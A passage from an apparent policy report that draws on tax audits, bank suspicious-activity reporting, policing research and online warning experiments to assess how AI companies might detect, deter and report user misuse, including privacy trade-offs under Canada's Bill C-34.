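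Kleven and colleagues note that participants in laboratory tax experiments cheat less when audits become more likely or penalties rise, but that the effect is quite small at realistic audit rates and penalties, and participants evade more than real taxpayers do. The lack of third-party reporting also helps to explain this difference. Kleven and colleagues had found no experiment in which anyone else reported the participants' income.

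### What people learn from an audit

The year after the audits, the taxpayers SKAT had audited raised their reported net income by 2,554 kroner (about $500) more than those it had not. This was 45% of the average amount the auditors had found in the same group. Their tax bills rose by 1,377 kroner more, or 55% of the tax the auditors had recovered. About nine-tenths of the extra income was self-reported. Income reported by third parties barely changed, presumably because people already knew they couldn't hide it.

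Kleven and colleagues think the audits raised people's estimates of the probability of detection. SKAT contacts a taxpayer about an audit only when its examiners think they may have found hidden income or an unjustified deduction. If an examiner looks at a return and misses the fraud, the taxpayer usually never hears about the audit. Taxpayers therefore hear mostly about audits that turned up a possible problem, which makes the agency look better at detecting fraud than it is.

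*Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, by Kasper and Alm, describes a laboratory experiment in which audits uncovered different shares of participants' undeclared income. Participants could see how effective their audit was, and they complied more after an effective audit and less after an ineffective one. Those who had been fairly compliant beforehand reacted most strongly. A check that misses most of what someone has done can therefore deter less than no check, because the person learns that the risk was smaller than they feared. An AI company could weaken deterrence in this way by banning only one of a fraudster's ten accounts.

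The reason for a check matters too. Earlier American studies found no clear effect of audits on later tax returns. Some of them used audits that the US tax authority had openly described as part of a random research programme. Taxpayers who know they were picked at random have little reason to expect another audit next year. Other studies used ordinary audits, where the authority picks suspicious returns. An unusual return often follows an unusual year, and income may go back to normal the next year with or without an audit, so it is hard to tell what the audit changed. The Danish design avoided both problems because SKAT chose people at random but didn't tell them the choice was random.

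The Danish comparison covers only the year after the audit, which is too short to tell whether the effect lasts. It may fade, because an audit probably works by raising someone's estimate of the risk of detection, and several years without hearing from the agency could lower that estimate again.

### How much a warning adds

In 2008 SKAT tested the threat of an audit separately from the experience of one. About a month before the filing deadline, it wrote to two-thirds of the employees in the study. It told half of them that it would certainly audit their return, and the other half that it would audit half of the people in their group. The remaining third received no letter. SKAT had already sent every taxpayer a return filled in with the third-party reports, so any change a person made afterward was self-reported.

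Without a letter, 13.4% of employees changed the net income on the form. A letter raised that share by 1.65 percentage points, or about an eighth. Nearly all the extra changes increased the person's taxable income. Letters warning of a certain audit had about twice the effect of letters warning of a 50% chance, which is roughly what the expected-sanction formula implies if people think the ordinary risk is small.

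The letters raised the audit probability from about 4% to 50% or 100%, yet fewer than 2% of people changed their returns as a result. Most employees had little self-reported income to correct, and many had nothing to hide. The letters also probably raised the detection probability much less than the audit probability, because an auditor may have no way of finding a cash payment.

A similar, earlier experiment in Minnesota found larger effects on people with more opportunity to cheat. In January 1995 the state's revenue department wrote to 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers that it would closely examine their state and federal returns, and that it might open earlier years' returns if it found irregularities. *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman 1996) compared them with a group that received no letter. Among people with incomes up to $100,000, the letter raised reported income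 by an average of $1,131 and state tax by $87, or about 6%. The sample contained unusually many business owners and people on low incomes. After adjusting for this, Coleman estimated that the letter raised state tax by about $41 a person. That estimate was not clearly different from zero, but a more precise measure, based on the balance due at filing, showed a clear effect.

The response was strongest among people with business or farm income who also paid estimated tax during the year, which suggests that no employer withheld tax on some of their income. Those with incomes up to $100,000 paid $186 more tax after a letter, almost 10% of what similar people paid without one. For everyone else in that income range, the increase was $36. In *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod also found a much stronger effect on people with more opportunity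 to evade.

Minnesota also tried persuasion without threats. It sent about 20,000 people a letter about the schools and services that taxes pay for, and another 20,000 a letter saying that most people pay what they owe. Coleman found a modest gain from the second letter and none from the first. Blumenthal and colleagues later analysed the same appeals and found no effect from either. Reminding AI users of a company's rules may likewise do little unless it changes what they expect to happen if they break them.

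### When high earners expect an audit

Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (1998), in *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance*, found that reported income "fell sharply" among Minnesotans with incomes above $100,000 who got the audit letter, compared with high earners who got no letter, contrary to the model's prediction. They suggest that an audit of a rich taxpayer works like a negotiation. A taxpayer who expects the auditor to find only some of the hidden income and then settle on a figure can use a low return as an opening offer.

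The evidence that the threat backfired is weak. Coleman's estimate of the average change in reported income, a fall of $1,945, has a standard error of almost $30,000 because high earners' incomes vary so much from year to year. A statistical test that gives less weight to extreme cases showed a modest negative effect. But high earners who received the letter were also more likely to declare an addition to their taxable income (21%, compared with 13% of those who didn't receive it). Coleman concluded that the reactions were mixed and that the net effect on tax was slight. The evidence that the threat didn't work on high earners as it had on others is stronger than the evidence that it made them less honest.

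The exception matters because a few people do most of the evading. Coleman cites US tax authority estimates that 12.3% of taxpayers account for 86.5% of unpaid tax. Averages can also miss the most capable evaders altogether. According to *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (2017), random audits are good at finding simple evasion, such as unreported self-employment income, but reveal little about evasion by the very rich. This is because the audits include too few very rich people, and because tracing money through legal and financial intermediaries takes far more work than a routine audit allows. The Danish and Minnesotan experiments are therefore mainly evidence about ordinary people using simple methods.

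### Corrected revenue, higher costs

Third-party reporting can fail even when the tax authority knows exactly who the taxpayer is, as happened in Ecuador. In 2011 and 2012, Ecuador's tax authority sent almost 8,000 notices to firms that had declared less revenue than their customers, banks and credit card companies had reported, asking them to correct their returns. This was its first large-scale use of such records. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) tracks how the firms responded.

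Most firms did nothing, and only between 11% and 19% filed a corrected return, depending on the year. Firms with large discrepancies were no more likely to respond than firms with small ones. Some firms never received the notice, which came by email. The authority also had little power to punish those that ignored it, because Ecuadorian law allowed prosecution for failing to correct a return only if an official had delivered a written notice in person. The authority had detected the discrepancies and attributed them to specific firms, but its threat failed because it lacked a credible sanction.

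The firms that did respond were careful about what they admitted. For two of the three tax years, the authority's notices stated how much revenue it had found, and more than a third of the firms that filed corrections declared exactly that amount. Firms that raised their reported revenue did so by about 93 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy. For the other year, the notices gave no figure, and firms raised their reported revenue by only about 36 cents per dollar, apparently because they underestimated how much the authority knew. Stating the figure led to larger corrections, but it also let firms see how little they could safely declare.

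Firms pay tax on profit, though, so they could undo the correction by declaring higher costs. For each extra dollar of revenue, they declared an average of 96 cents in extra costs, most often under the heading "Other Administrative Costs". The combined effect on taxable profit was

(1 − 0.96) × 0.93 ≈ 0.037,

or 3.7 cents for each dollar of revenue that a firm had failed to report. At Ecuador's 25% tax rate, the government gained less than one cent. Some of the new costs may have been real, but the authority had only partial records of what firms spent, and it couldn't tell real costs from invented ones without an expensive audit in person.

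This is displacement within a single tax return. Carrillo and colleagues point to similar behaviour in the Philippines, where importers switched to another method of avoiding customs duty after officials began enforcing the rules on the first. Anyone who measured only declared revenue in Ecuador, or only the targeted method in the Philippines, would have counted the enforcement as a success.

### How AI users differ from taxpayers

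The tax experiments support the claim that people respond to the chance of being caught. They also suggest that this deterrent effect depends on conditions that most AI services don't meet.

| | Danish wage earner | Ecuadorian firm that received a notice | AI user with an ordinary account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agency has a name and address | The authority has a tax number and a contact | The company may have only unverified details |
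| Independent records | Employers and banks report nearly all income | Other parties report much revenue, but costs only in part | Few records of purpose, or of what the user does next |
| Result of detection | The agency corrects the tax bill | Most firms ignored the notice | The company can restrict or close the account |
| Next occasion | Another return to the same agency | Another return to the same authority | Possibly a new account or another provider |

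An AI company has one advantage over a tax authority, because its logs contain the request itself and the model's answer, while a tax return is the taxpayer's own summary of events the authority never saw. If the wording alone shows that a request is harmful, the company doesn't need outside confirmation of the kind that employers and banks give a tax authority.

For many requests, the company lacks a reliable record of the user's purpose. A user's claim to be testing a network under contract resembles self-reported income, because the company usually has only the user's word for it. Vetting helps, but a user's written attestation is still self-reported. A statement from the network's owner listing the systems to be tested and the dates would be closer to third-party reporting. Software could then compare that statement with what the user asks the model to do and flag any mismatch without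 a lengthy investigation.

Records that confirm why someone is using an AI system would be harder to collect than wage reports. Employers and banks already record what they pay people, and governments can require them to share the figures, but nobody routinely records why a person wants an exploit or a persuasive letter. A network's owner might also object to telling an AI company about its security tests. Matching records are therefore most realistic for a few professional uses, where an employer or client can confirm the work.

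Even a good matching record would cover only some of a user's conduct. A dishonest security tester could use the monitored model on the authorised network and an open-weight model on a different target, much as Ecuadorian firms corrected their reported revenue but also reported higher costs. Tax officials receive both figures on the same return, whereas an AI company can't see what its users do with a competitor's model, so it is even less likely to notice the shift.

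A tax authority can also recover some or all of its loss years later by collecting the unpaid tax, and Minnesota specifically threatened in its letters to reopen old returns. An AI company can't take back an exploit once a user has it. If the company deletes its logs after 30 days, a user who hasn't been caught by then no longer has to worry about a later review of those logs.

An AI company could still run a similar experiment. It could randomly choose some accounts, tell their holders that it will review all their sessions for the next month, and review an equal number of other accounts without warning. If the warned group misused the system less, the difference would measure how much the threat reduced misuse of that service. To find out whether total misuse had fallen, the company would also need evidence from outside its logs, such as reports from victims or records from other providers.

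## What does bank monitoring show, and does its model suit AI?

Employers report everyone's wages to the tax authority. Banks have a harder job, because the law also expects them to judge which customers look like criminals and report them to the government. An AI company makes a similar judgement when it reviews flagged accounts, so banking is the obvious model for having AI companies report misuse.

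### From opening an account to filing a report

Bank monitoring rules aim to stop money laundering, which mostly means moving the proceeds of crime until they look legitimate. In the United States, the rules go back to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. A bank first establishes and records a customer's identity, then monitors the customer's transactions for as long as the account is open. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (Pavlidis, Chatzichristofis and Gavriil, 2026) describes how this monitoring has changed. Older software flagged transactions that matched a fixed rule, while newer systems learn patterns from large networks of payments and may flag a transfer that looks ordinary by itself. Staff review the alerts, but the number of alerts and the opacity of the models limit how much this review can add.

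American banks file two main kinds of report. They must report any cash transaction above $10,000, whether or not it looks odd. Launderers split large deposits into smaller ones to avoid this, so since 1996 banks have also had to file a suspicious activity report on anything they consider suspicious. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, explains that regulators left "suspicious" vague on purpose, so that launderers would have no clear rule to work around. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, where investigators search them.

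Confidentiality rules, including bans on "tipping off", limit what the bank can tell the customer. This protects investigations but removes one source of deterrence, because a launderer may not learn that his bank has reported him until the police arrive. Danish taxpayers, by contrast, declared more income after an audit they knew about. An AI company that bans an account at once lets the misuser know that someone noticed, but gives up the chance to watch what the misuser does next.

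### What 4.8 million reports produce

According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), American institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that year (up from 4.3 million in 2022) and 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions. The FBI arrested 5,957 people whose cases had some tie to these filings, and courts convicted 2,795, or roughly one FBI conviction for every 1,700 suspicious activity reports. This ratio understates the system's results because several reports often concern one person, cases take years, and other agencies use the same data.

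Figures from the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, are more informative. In 88.6% of the cases they opened in 2025, a bank or other business had already filed a report involving the main suspect, but only 11.7% of their investigations began with such a report. Bank reports therefore seem to help most after something else has drawn attention to a suspect. In terms of Becker's condition, they raise the chance that a noticed crime is punished more than the chance that a crime is noticed at all. Investigations that involved these reports and led to a recommendation to prosecute had a 98% conviction rate and an average sentence of 42 months.

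Bank monitoring can also recover money. The same IRS cases brought in an average of $454 million a year in forfeited assets between 2023 and 2025. A separate FinCEN programme tries to stop stolen money on its way abroad. Of the $362.6 million in thefts reported to it in 2025, its partners froze half and returned $95.5 million, or 26%, to victims.

Nobody knows what share of all criminal money these sums represent, because nobody knows the total. Takáts cites a 2001 FBI estimate that $600 billion to $1.5 trillion was laundered worldwide each year, and a guess by some lawmakers that half of it passed through American banks. Half of the low estimate is $300 billion, and the IRS forfeitures are about 0.15% of that. If other agencies recovered ten times as much as the IRS, the total would still be under 2%. These percentages are very rough, because the FBI estimate is old and may count the same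 dollar several times as it moves between accounts. The definition of criminal earnings matters just as much. One estimate that Takáts uses put American criminal earnings in 2000 at 2.3% of GDP without tax evasion and nearly 8% with it.

FREE Policy Brief's *Sanctions Enforcement and Money Laundering* notes that many critics call the system ineffective. They can point to a small recovery rate, but not a precise one. As with tax audits, a low rate also doesn't show whether monitoring deters criminals, because those who never tried to use a bank don't appear in the figures.

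### When more reports carry less information

Takáts developed the first formal model of how a duty to report can defeat itself, and named the problem after the boy who cried wolf. In the model, a bank gets a rough signal of whether a transfer is laundering and decides whether to report it. A short report can't convey how suspicious the transfer looked. If the government prosecutes laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank, but it never fines the bank for reporting an innocent customer.

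Let β be the chance that a transfer is laundering, given the bank's signal. Let I be the chance that the government uncovers laundering in an unreported transfer, F the fine, and c the cost of filing a report. The bank files a report when the expected fine for silence exceeds the cost of filing:

β·I·F > c.

Suppose that 1% of transfers are laundering and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. A transfer that looks suspicious then has an 8.3% chance of being laundering, and one that looks innocent has a 0.11% chance. Ignoring the cost of monitoring, if a report costs $50 and the government uncovers 5% of unreported laundering, the bank's behaviour depends on the fine as follows.

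| Fine for a missed case | What the bank reports | Chance that a reported transfer is laundering |
|---|---|---|
| Below $12,000 | Nothing | No reports |
| $12,000 to $892,000 | Transfers that look suspicious | 8.3% |
| Above $892,000 | Every transfer | 1% |

In the last row, banks report every transfer, so a report gives investigators no information. Takáts shows that prosecutions then fall back to the level they would be at with no reports.

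The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because a government that worries more about laundering will investigate more. If it doubles the share of unreported laundering it uncovers to 10%, the bank starts reporting everything at a fine of $446,000 instead of $892,000. Becker's case for severe penalties doesn't apply because the bank is an informant, not the criminal. Takáts suggests lower fines, a period free of fines for banks that report well, or a fee for each report. In the example, a $50 fee would double the upper limit on the fine to about $1.8 million.

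Cheap reporting makes the problem worse, and AI companies' software could write and send a report almost for free. At 50 cents a report, the upper limit in the example drops from $892,000 to $8,920.

American data from around 2000 fit the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks' suspicious activity reports grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained in 2005 that banks were filing reports whether or not the conduct was suspicious. But prosecutions would also fall if heavier enforcement had deterred laundering, and Takáts rules this out only with rough estimates that the volume of laundering stayed constant.

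Better evidence from Italy suggests the opposite. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared the reports that banks filed before and after on-site inspections with those of other banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities then intervened in some way, and the increase was not limited to poor-quality reports. The Italian authorities examined how banks monitored transactions, while the fine in Takáts's model depends only on whether the bank missed a case. Pressure to report need not produce useless reports if someone also examines how the company decides what to report.

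### Money that moved to another haven

Bank data can deter tax evasion only if tax authorities can obtain it. In April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties to exchange bank information. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year, and the G20 declared the era of bank secrecy over.

Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, tested that claim with confidential figures on who held deposits where from the end of 2003 to mid-2011, including detailed data for 13 havens. A treaty between, say, France and Switzerland reduced French deposits in Swiss banks by about 11%. French deposits then rose in havens that had no treaty with France. Two years after the crackdown began, havens as a whole held as much money as before, but those with few treaties had gained at the expense of those with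 many. Data on Swiss accounts also showed no sign that their owners had begun to declare more income.

The treaties posed only a small threat to tax evaders. To get information, a government had to name a taxpayer and already have good grounds for suspicion. The United States made 894 requests under more than 80 treaties between 2006 and 2010, although one Swiss bank had admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Many evaders may have left their money where it was because they saw little danger. The deposit data also include companies' money and don't identify the owners of shell companies, so evaders' true response may have been larger than 11%.

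Even so, the threat was strong enough to make depositors move their money, but not to make them bring it home. Johannesen and Zucman conclude that one agreement covering all havens would work better than treaties between pairs of countries. A reporting duty on AI companies would have the same weakness if it covered only some of them. It would also have a weakness the G20 did not face, because people can run open-weight models on their own computers without going through a company that has to report them.

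### The first prosecution

Insider trading, which means trading shares on confidential information, makes other investors wary, so they demand a higher return for holding shares. This return is called the cost of equity, and it should fall if a ban on insider trading works.

*The World Price of Insider Trading* (Bhattacharya and Daouk, 2002) covers all 103 countries that had stock markets. Of these, 87 had laws against insider trading, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone under them. After controlling for other influences, the paper found that the cost of equity did not change when a country passed its law but fell significantly after the first prosecution.

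This is indirect evidence of deterrence, because it measures the return investors demanded and not how often insiders traded. Countries may also start to prosecute when their markets are improving for other reasons. In *When No Law is Better Than a Good Law*, Bhattacharya and Daouk (2009) tried to correct for this. They found that the cost of equity rose when a country passed an insider trading law and failed to enforce it, though only in emerging markets. They suggest that scrupulous insiders obey the law anyway, which leaves more profit for the rest. They also cite a study by Bris that found insider trading became more common and more profitable after enforcement began, so whether enforcement deters it remains an open question.

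An AI company's usage policy likewise probably deters little until people hear of someone being punished for breaking it. The perverse effect is less likely to carry over because, by Bhattacharya and Daouk's reasoning, it arises only when breaking the rule also protects the rule-breaker from others who break it. Insider information offers that protection, but writing scam letters with a chatbot doesn't.

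### Two models for a legal duty

de Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, asks which existing American law could serve as a model for monitoring AI misuse, with catastrophic misuse such as bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure chiefly in mind. At the time, AI companies could already hand information to the authorities in an emergency, or when served with legal process, but had no clear duty to report what they found.

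One model is the law on child sexual abuse material. An online service that finds such material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but has no duty to search for it. De Mello Barreto warns that a similar rule for AI could discourage companies from monitoring their users, since they would have to pay for the monitoring and report what they found, and could avoid both by not looking. Some might even make monitoring impossible by running models on users' own devices, or by adopting encryption that lets a server compute an answer without decrypting the question. Encryption already has this effect at Meta, which reports abuse material from public Facebook pages but can't detect it in encrypted WhatsApp messages.

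The Bank Secrecy Act is the other model. It requires banks to keep records of customers and transactions and to file reports. Regulators fine banks for what they miss, so failing to look doesn't protect a bank, but reporting too much can, as Takáts describes. The Act's weakness is therefore too many reports, while the first law's is too little monitoring.

American constitutional law makes it hard to combine the strengths of both. The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, but not from searches by private companies on their own initiative. Federal appeals courts have upheld the child abuse reporting law largely because companies remain free not to search. One of them said in *United States v. Rosenow* that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". That freedom also lets a company avoid finding anything by not searching.

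A duty to keep records is easier to defend constitutionally than a duty to search, at least for banks. The Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act in 1974, noting that the government still needed legal process to see the records and that the duty covered specific kinds of transaction and was clearly linked to law enforcement. A comparable AI law might require companies to retain logs that match a short list of dangerous patterns. Italian-style inspections of how companies review those logs would then address the temptation not to look, without fining companies for each missed case. But if an inspector in effect dictated the searches, the constitutional problem with a duty to search would return.

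### Warnings between companies

De Mello Barreto also argues for reporting because a banned user can move to a competitor, or divide a project among several companies' models so that no company sees all of it. A central body that received reports could warn other companies.

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act already lets registered banks and other financial institutions share information with one another about suspected money laundering or terrorism. About 7,200 institutions had registered by 2025, and some 65,000 suspicious activity reports, 1.4% of the total, mentioned information shared this way. Another section lets investigators ask thousands of institutions at once whether they hold accounts for a suspect. In 2025, investigators made requests covering 6,883 people and companies and received 64,259 positive responses, an average of about nine each.

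Those matches are possible because banks know their customers' names. An AI company that shares only an email address and a card number will lose track of anyone who changes both. The small number of companies running the strongest models would help. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* shows similar concentration in banking, where ten institutions filed about 45% of suspicious activity reports. But sharing also multiplies the harm from mistakes, because a false flag could shut an innocent user out of every major model instead of just one company's, with no way to find out why.

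### What lawmakers proposed in 2026

The question became urgent in Canada in February 2026, when a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT conversations in June 2025 and banned the account. Owen and Hayes (2026) recount in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that employees debated whether to tell the police, and that the company's leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold for doing so.

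The government responded with Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. According to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026), the bill would require chatbot companies to act responsibly, which includes reducing the risk of harmful content and having a protocol for crises that involve self-harm, suicide or violence. Companies would also have to publish a safety plan. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault says the plan must describe any procedure for referring serious risks to the police and disclose how often the company uses it. *Bill C-34 at a glance*, a summary by the law firm Osler, says the bill would not require companies to search proactively for harmful content.

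The bill would therefore require companies to disclose their reporting practices but impose no general duty to report users. In practice, it may still push them to report. A new regulator could issue guidance on when to contact the police, and GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, puts the maximum penalty for breaking the law at C$20 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater. A company unsure of what the regulator expects might report more than it needs to, for the reason Takáts gives. The bill lets companies defend themselves by showing due diligence, which should reduce that pressure. On 5 December 2026, MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that the committee studying the bill had one day of testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year.

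American state bills have mostly addressed other problems. In Gluck and Fryc's tracker of chatbot legislation, "transparency reporting" means reports that companies publish or send to an attorney general, not reports to the police about users. The PAUSE Act, a bill in the California Assembly, would require companies that offer companion chatbots to have a system for dealing with users' "credible crisis expressions".

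### The cost to privacy

A bank record shows whom someone paid, while a conversation with a chatbot may contain a medical worry, a confession or an angry fantasy that the person would never act on. Bill C-34 exempts private messaging between people but covers conversations with chatbots, even though people may tell a chatbot things they wouldn't tell a friend. Before the bill appeared, Geist (2026), in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI Chatbots*, objected to using online harms law to regulate chatbots.

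Courts have begun to distinguish between kinds of records. Under the older American rule, people lose constitutional protection for information they hand to a company, which would leave chat logs as exposed as bank records. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court protected the location data that phone companies hold. De Mello Barreto draws three tests from the case: how revealing the data are, how much they cover, and whether people can avoid producing them. Chat logs are clearly revealing. They cover more as more people use AI, and they may become hard to avoid if AI becomes part of ordinary software. A law that required companies to monitor everything might then fail in court, even though the Bank Secrecy Act survived.

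The Department of Justice Canada's statement on the bill, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection against unreasonable search among the constitutional rights at stake. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, which a Canadian civil liberties group republished, argues that companies will treat the duty to describe police referrals as encouragement to make them. Police might then receive private conversations that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain.

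Reporting users to the police could affect many innocent people. Suppose that 100 of a service's 100 million users are planning a killing, and that after human review the company reports 90% of them and one in 10,000 of everyone else. The police would receive 90 correct reports and about 10,000 wrong ones, so more than 99% of their inquiries would be into innocent people. They would also receive those people's private conversations. Emily Laidlaw, a specialist in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, called reporting every suspicion "just not workable" in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026). She favours a narrowly drafted duty to report serious threats.

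Monitoring that people know about can also drive away those who have done nothing wrong. The clearest case so far is the banks, healthcare providers and law firms that could not adopt Fable 5 while Anthropic insisted on retaining all its traffic. They owe confidentiality to others, so their reaction is weak evidence of how often private individuals censor themselves. An individual who worries about surveillance can just not ask a question, and the company would have no lost contract to alert it. The loss may be greatest among people with violent or suicidal thoughts, who might have accepted help from a chatbot they trusted not to call the police.

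Many people seem willing to accept some reporting anyway. In a 2026 survey by the Canadian news site The Logic, 77% of responding subscribers supported a duty to report suspected imminent violence, although nearly all had reservations about trusting the companies with their privacy. Subscribers to a business publication aren't typical of the public, and the case for reporting is strongest when violence is imminent.

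De Mello Barreto suggests safeguards that would limit the damage. Software would scan only for defined signs of catastrophic misuse. Companies could not send unflagged conversations to the government in bulk, and would have to delete the data after a set period unless a warrant preserved it. Police could not use the data to pursue lesser offences, an independent board would watch for gradual expansion of the monitoring, and users could sue over improper access. These limits would make the regime much easier to defend but also narrow what it can deter. Someone who used a chatbot to write scam letters would fall outside it and face only the company's own sanctions.

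## Do criminals, online and off, respond to the chance of being caught?

Tax agencies and banks usually know who they are dealing with, and most of those people have wages, a business or savings to lose. Criminals often have less to lose and try harder to stay unidentified, so they are a harder test of whether the chance of being caught deters people. Most of the research is on street crime. In *Deterrence*, Nagin reviews that research and narrows the conclusion he had reached with Durlauf, that making punishment more certain deters crime better than making it more severe.

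In his view, the likelihood of being caught is what deters people. Almost all the evidence concerns the chance of arrest, and it doesn't show that making prison more likely after an arrest deters anyone.

In Becker's condition, doubling the chance of conviction deters as much as doubling the chance of arrest. One reason this may be wrong is that arrest is costly in itself, because friends, relatives and employers hear of it. Let a be the chance of arrest, i this informal cost, q the chance that a formal sanction follows, and s the cost of that sanction. The expected cost of offending is then

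a(i + q·s).

If i is $20,000 and q·s is $6,000, doubling a doubles the total, while doubling q raises it by only 23%. When someone loses an AI account held under a false name, i, the informal cost, is close to zero because nobody they know finds out.

### Longer sentences

Nagin picks out five studies of the threat of prison as convincing, and their results range from no effect to a large one. The largest effect came from a randomised trial with people who had not paid court-ordered fines. The imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay. The courts knew who owed the money, and jail was very likely for anyone who still refused.

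California's "three strikes" law had a moderate effect. People with two qualifying convictions faced 25 years or more for a third, and their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of similar people with one. But the extra years in prison probably cost far more than the prevented crime would have. In Richmond, Virginia, the threat of longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect. In Florida, offending barely changed when young people turned 18 and could be punished as adults.

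Nagin infers that short prison sentences deter crime and that adding years to long ones deters little more. This suggests that AI companies' own sanctions, though light, could deter misuse, but only where misusers are nearly certain to receive them.

### Officers on the street

The evidence that a higher chance of being caught deters crime comes mainly from changes in policing. In September 1944, German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force. Robbery and other street crimes rose sharply, while fraud rose less, presumably because it had never depended much on whether an officer was in sight.

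Researchers have since run randomised trials of more modest changes. In Minneapolis, 3% of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police. Sherman and Weisburd had the police roughly double their patrols at some of these hot spots, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. Braga reviewed nine evaluations of such policing, and seven found significant reductions in crime. There was no sign that much crime had moved to the surrounding streets, and in some cases it fell there too.

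These results support detection-only safeguards less than they seem to. Nagin distinguishes between police officers acting as sentinels, whose presence averts crimes, and officers catching offenders afterwards. He thinks most of the deterrence comes from sentinels, and finds little strong evidence that catching offenders deters others. An officer on the corner can also step in and stop a robbery, so patrols deter partly by making crimes less likely to succeed. A company that reviews its logs the next day is more like a detective, because it finds misuse only after it has happened.

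### What offenders believe

In surveys, people who think they would probably be caught report less offending, or less intention to offend. This doesn't prove that the belief restrains them, because people who offend often and get away with it may learn that the risk is low.

The US National Institute of Justice, summarising Nagin's work in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), says severe sentences deter little partly because criminals know little about the sanctions for specific crimes. Even a change that offenders notice may have little effect. In one of Nagin's five studies, Hjalmarsson asked young American men how likely they were to go to jail if they stole a car. Their estimates rose by an average of 5.2 percentage points when they reached the age at which adult courts take over, but there was no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing.

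NIJ adds that seeing an officer with handcuffs and a radio is more likely to influence a criminal than a new law with heavier penalties. The nearest equivalent online is a warning that appears just as someone is about to offend.

### Warnings on decoy websites

Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of automated messages on internet users*, tested such warnings in Australia with a decoy. They advertised a fake pornography site, "Just Barely Legal", on a working fitness website they had set up. The fake site stood in for illegal images of children. They randomly divided 419 people who tried to visit it into five groups. One group went straight to the site's entrance page, and the other four first saw a full-screen warning, either about the harm such material does or about the police.

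One warning said that viewing the material "may be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest". Of the people who saw it, 48% tried to enter the site, compared with 73% of those who saw no warning, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes. With about 100 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be between 12 and 38 percentage points.

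A second trial had a similar result. Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, advertised free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman, and 528 people clicked. Without a warning, 60% tried to enter the site. The share fell to 43% among people who read a warning that sharing sexual images of anyone who looks under 18 is a crime, and to 38% among those who also watched an animation of a man uploading a picture and being arrested.

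Prichard and colleagues think such warnings work by raising the perceived risk. The animation gives some reason to doubt this, because showing an arrest made a difference of only five points, which could easily be chance. Some people may have turned back because they learned that the act was a crime, or because a message interrupted them. The control groups saw no message, so the trials can't separate the effect of the interruption from the effect of the threat. The trials also measured only attempts to enter one site, and someone who turned back could have found similar material elsewhere within minutes.

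A much larger project leaves the same question open. When people in Britain searched the pornography site Pornhub for one of more than 28,000 banned terms, they saw a warning and a chatbot that directed them to a helpline. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that helped develop the chatbot, reports in its *reThink Chatbot evaluation* that the chatbot appeared 2.8 million times between March 2022 and August 2023, and that independent researchers found a fall in searches for abuse material. The IWF also reports that in most sessions that triggered the warning, the user did not appear to search for such material again. Some users may have gone to other sites. Pornhub also bans the terms, so the warning was combined with a preventive control.

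### Banners for intruders

In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon and colleagues (2014) set up decoy computers, some of which showed a warning banner to anyone who broke in. They recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers in one experiment and 3,768 on 502 computers in another. The banner shortened intruders' visits, but it didn't make them leave at once or come less often. It shortened repeat visits less on computers with a lot of bandwidth, which are more useful to an attacker.

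A shorter intrusion may do less damage, but an intruder can still steal a file quickly. If people misusing an AI service cut their sessions short, reviewers would also have less evidence to notice.

Vetterl (2020), in *Honeypots in the age of universal attacks and the Internet of Things*, disputes even this limited result. In two year-long studies, he found that warnings did not deter intruders. Nearly all the intruders were automated programs, and there were orders of magnitude fewer human intruders than earlier researchers had assumed. *Empirical Studies Based on Honeypots*, a thesis that also used decoy computers, found that surveillance had no significant effect on attacks overall, though it changed the behaviour of attackers from a few countries.

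A threat of prosecution doesn't deter a program that breaks into thousands of machines. People can also misuse AI models through scripts, in which case a warning in the model's reply might go unread. The company would have to contact the account holder some other way.

### Raids on services that sell attacks

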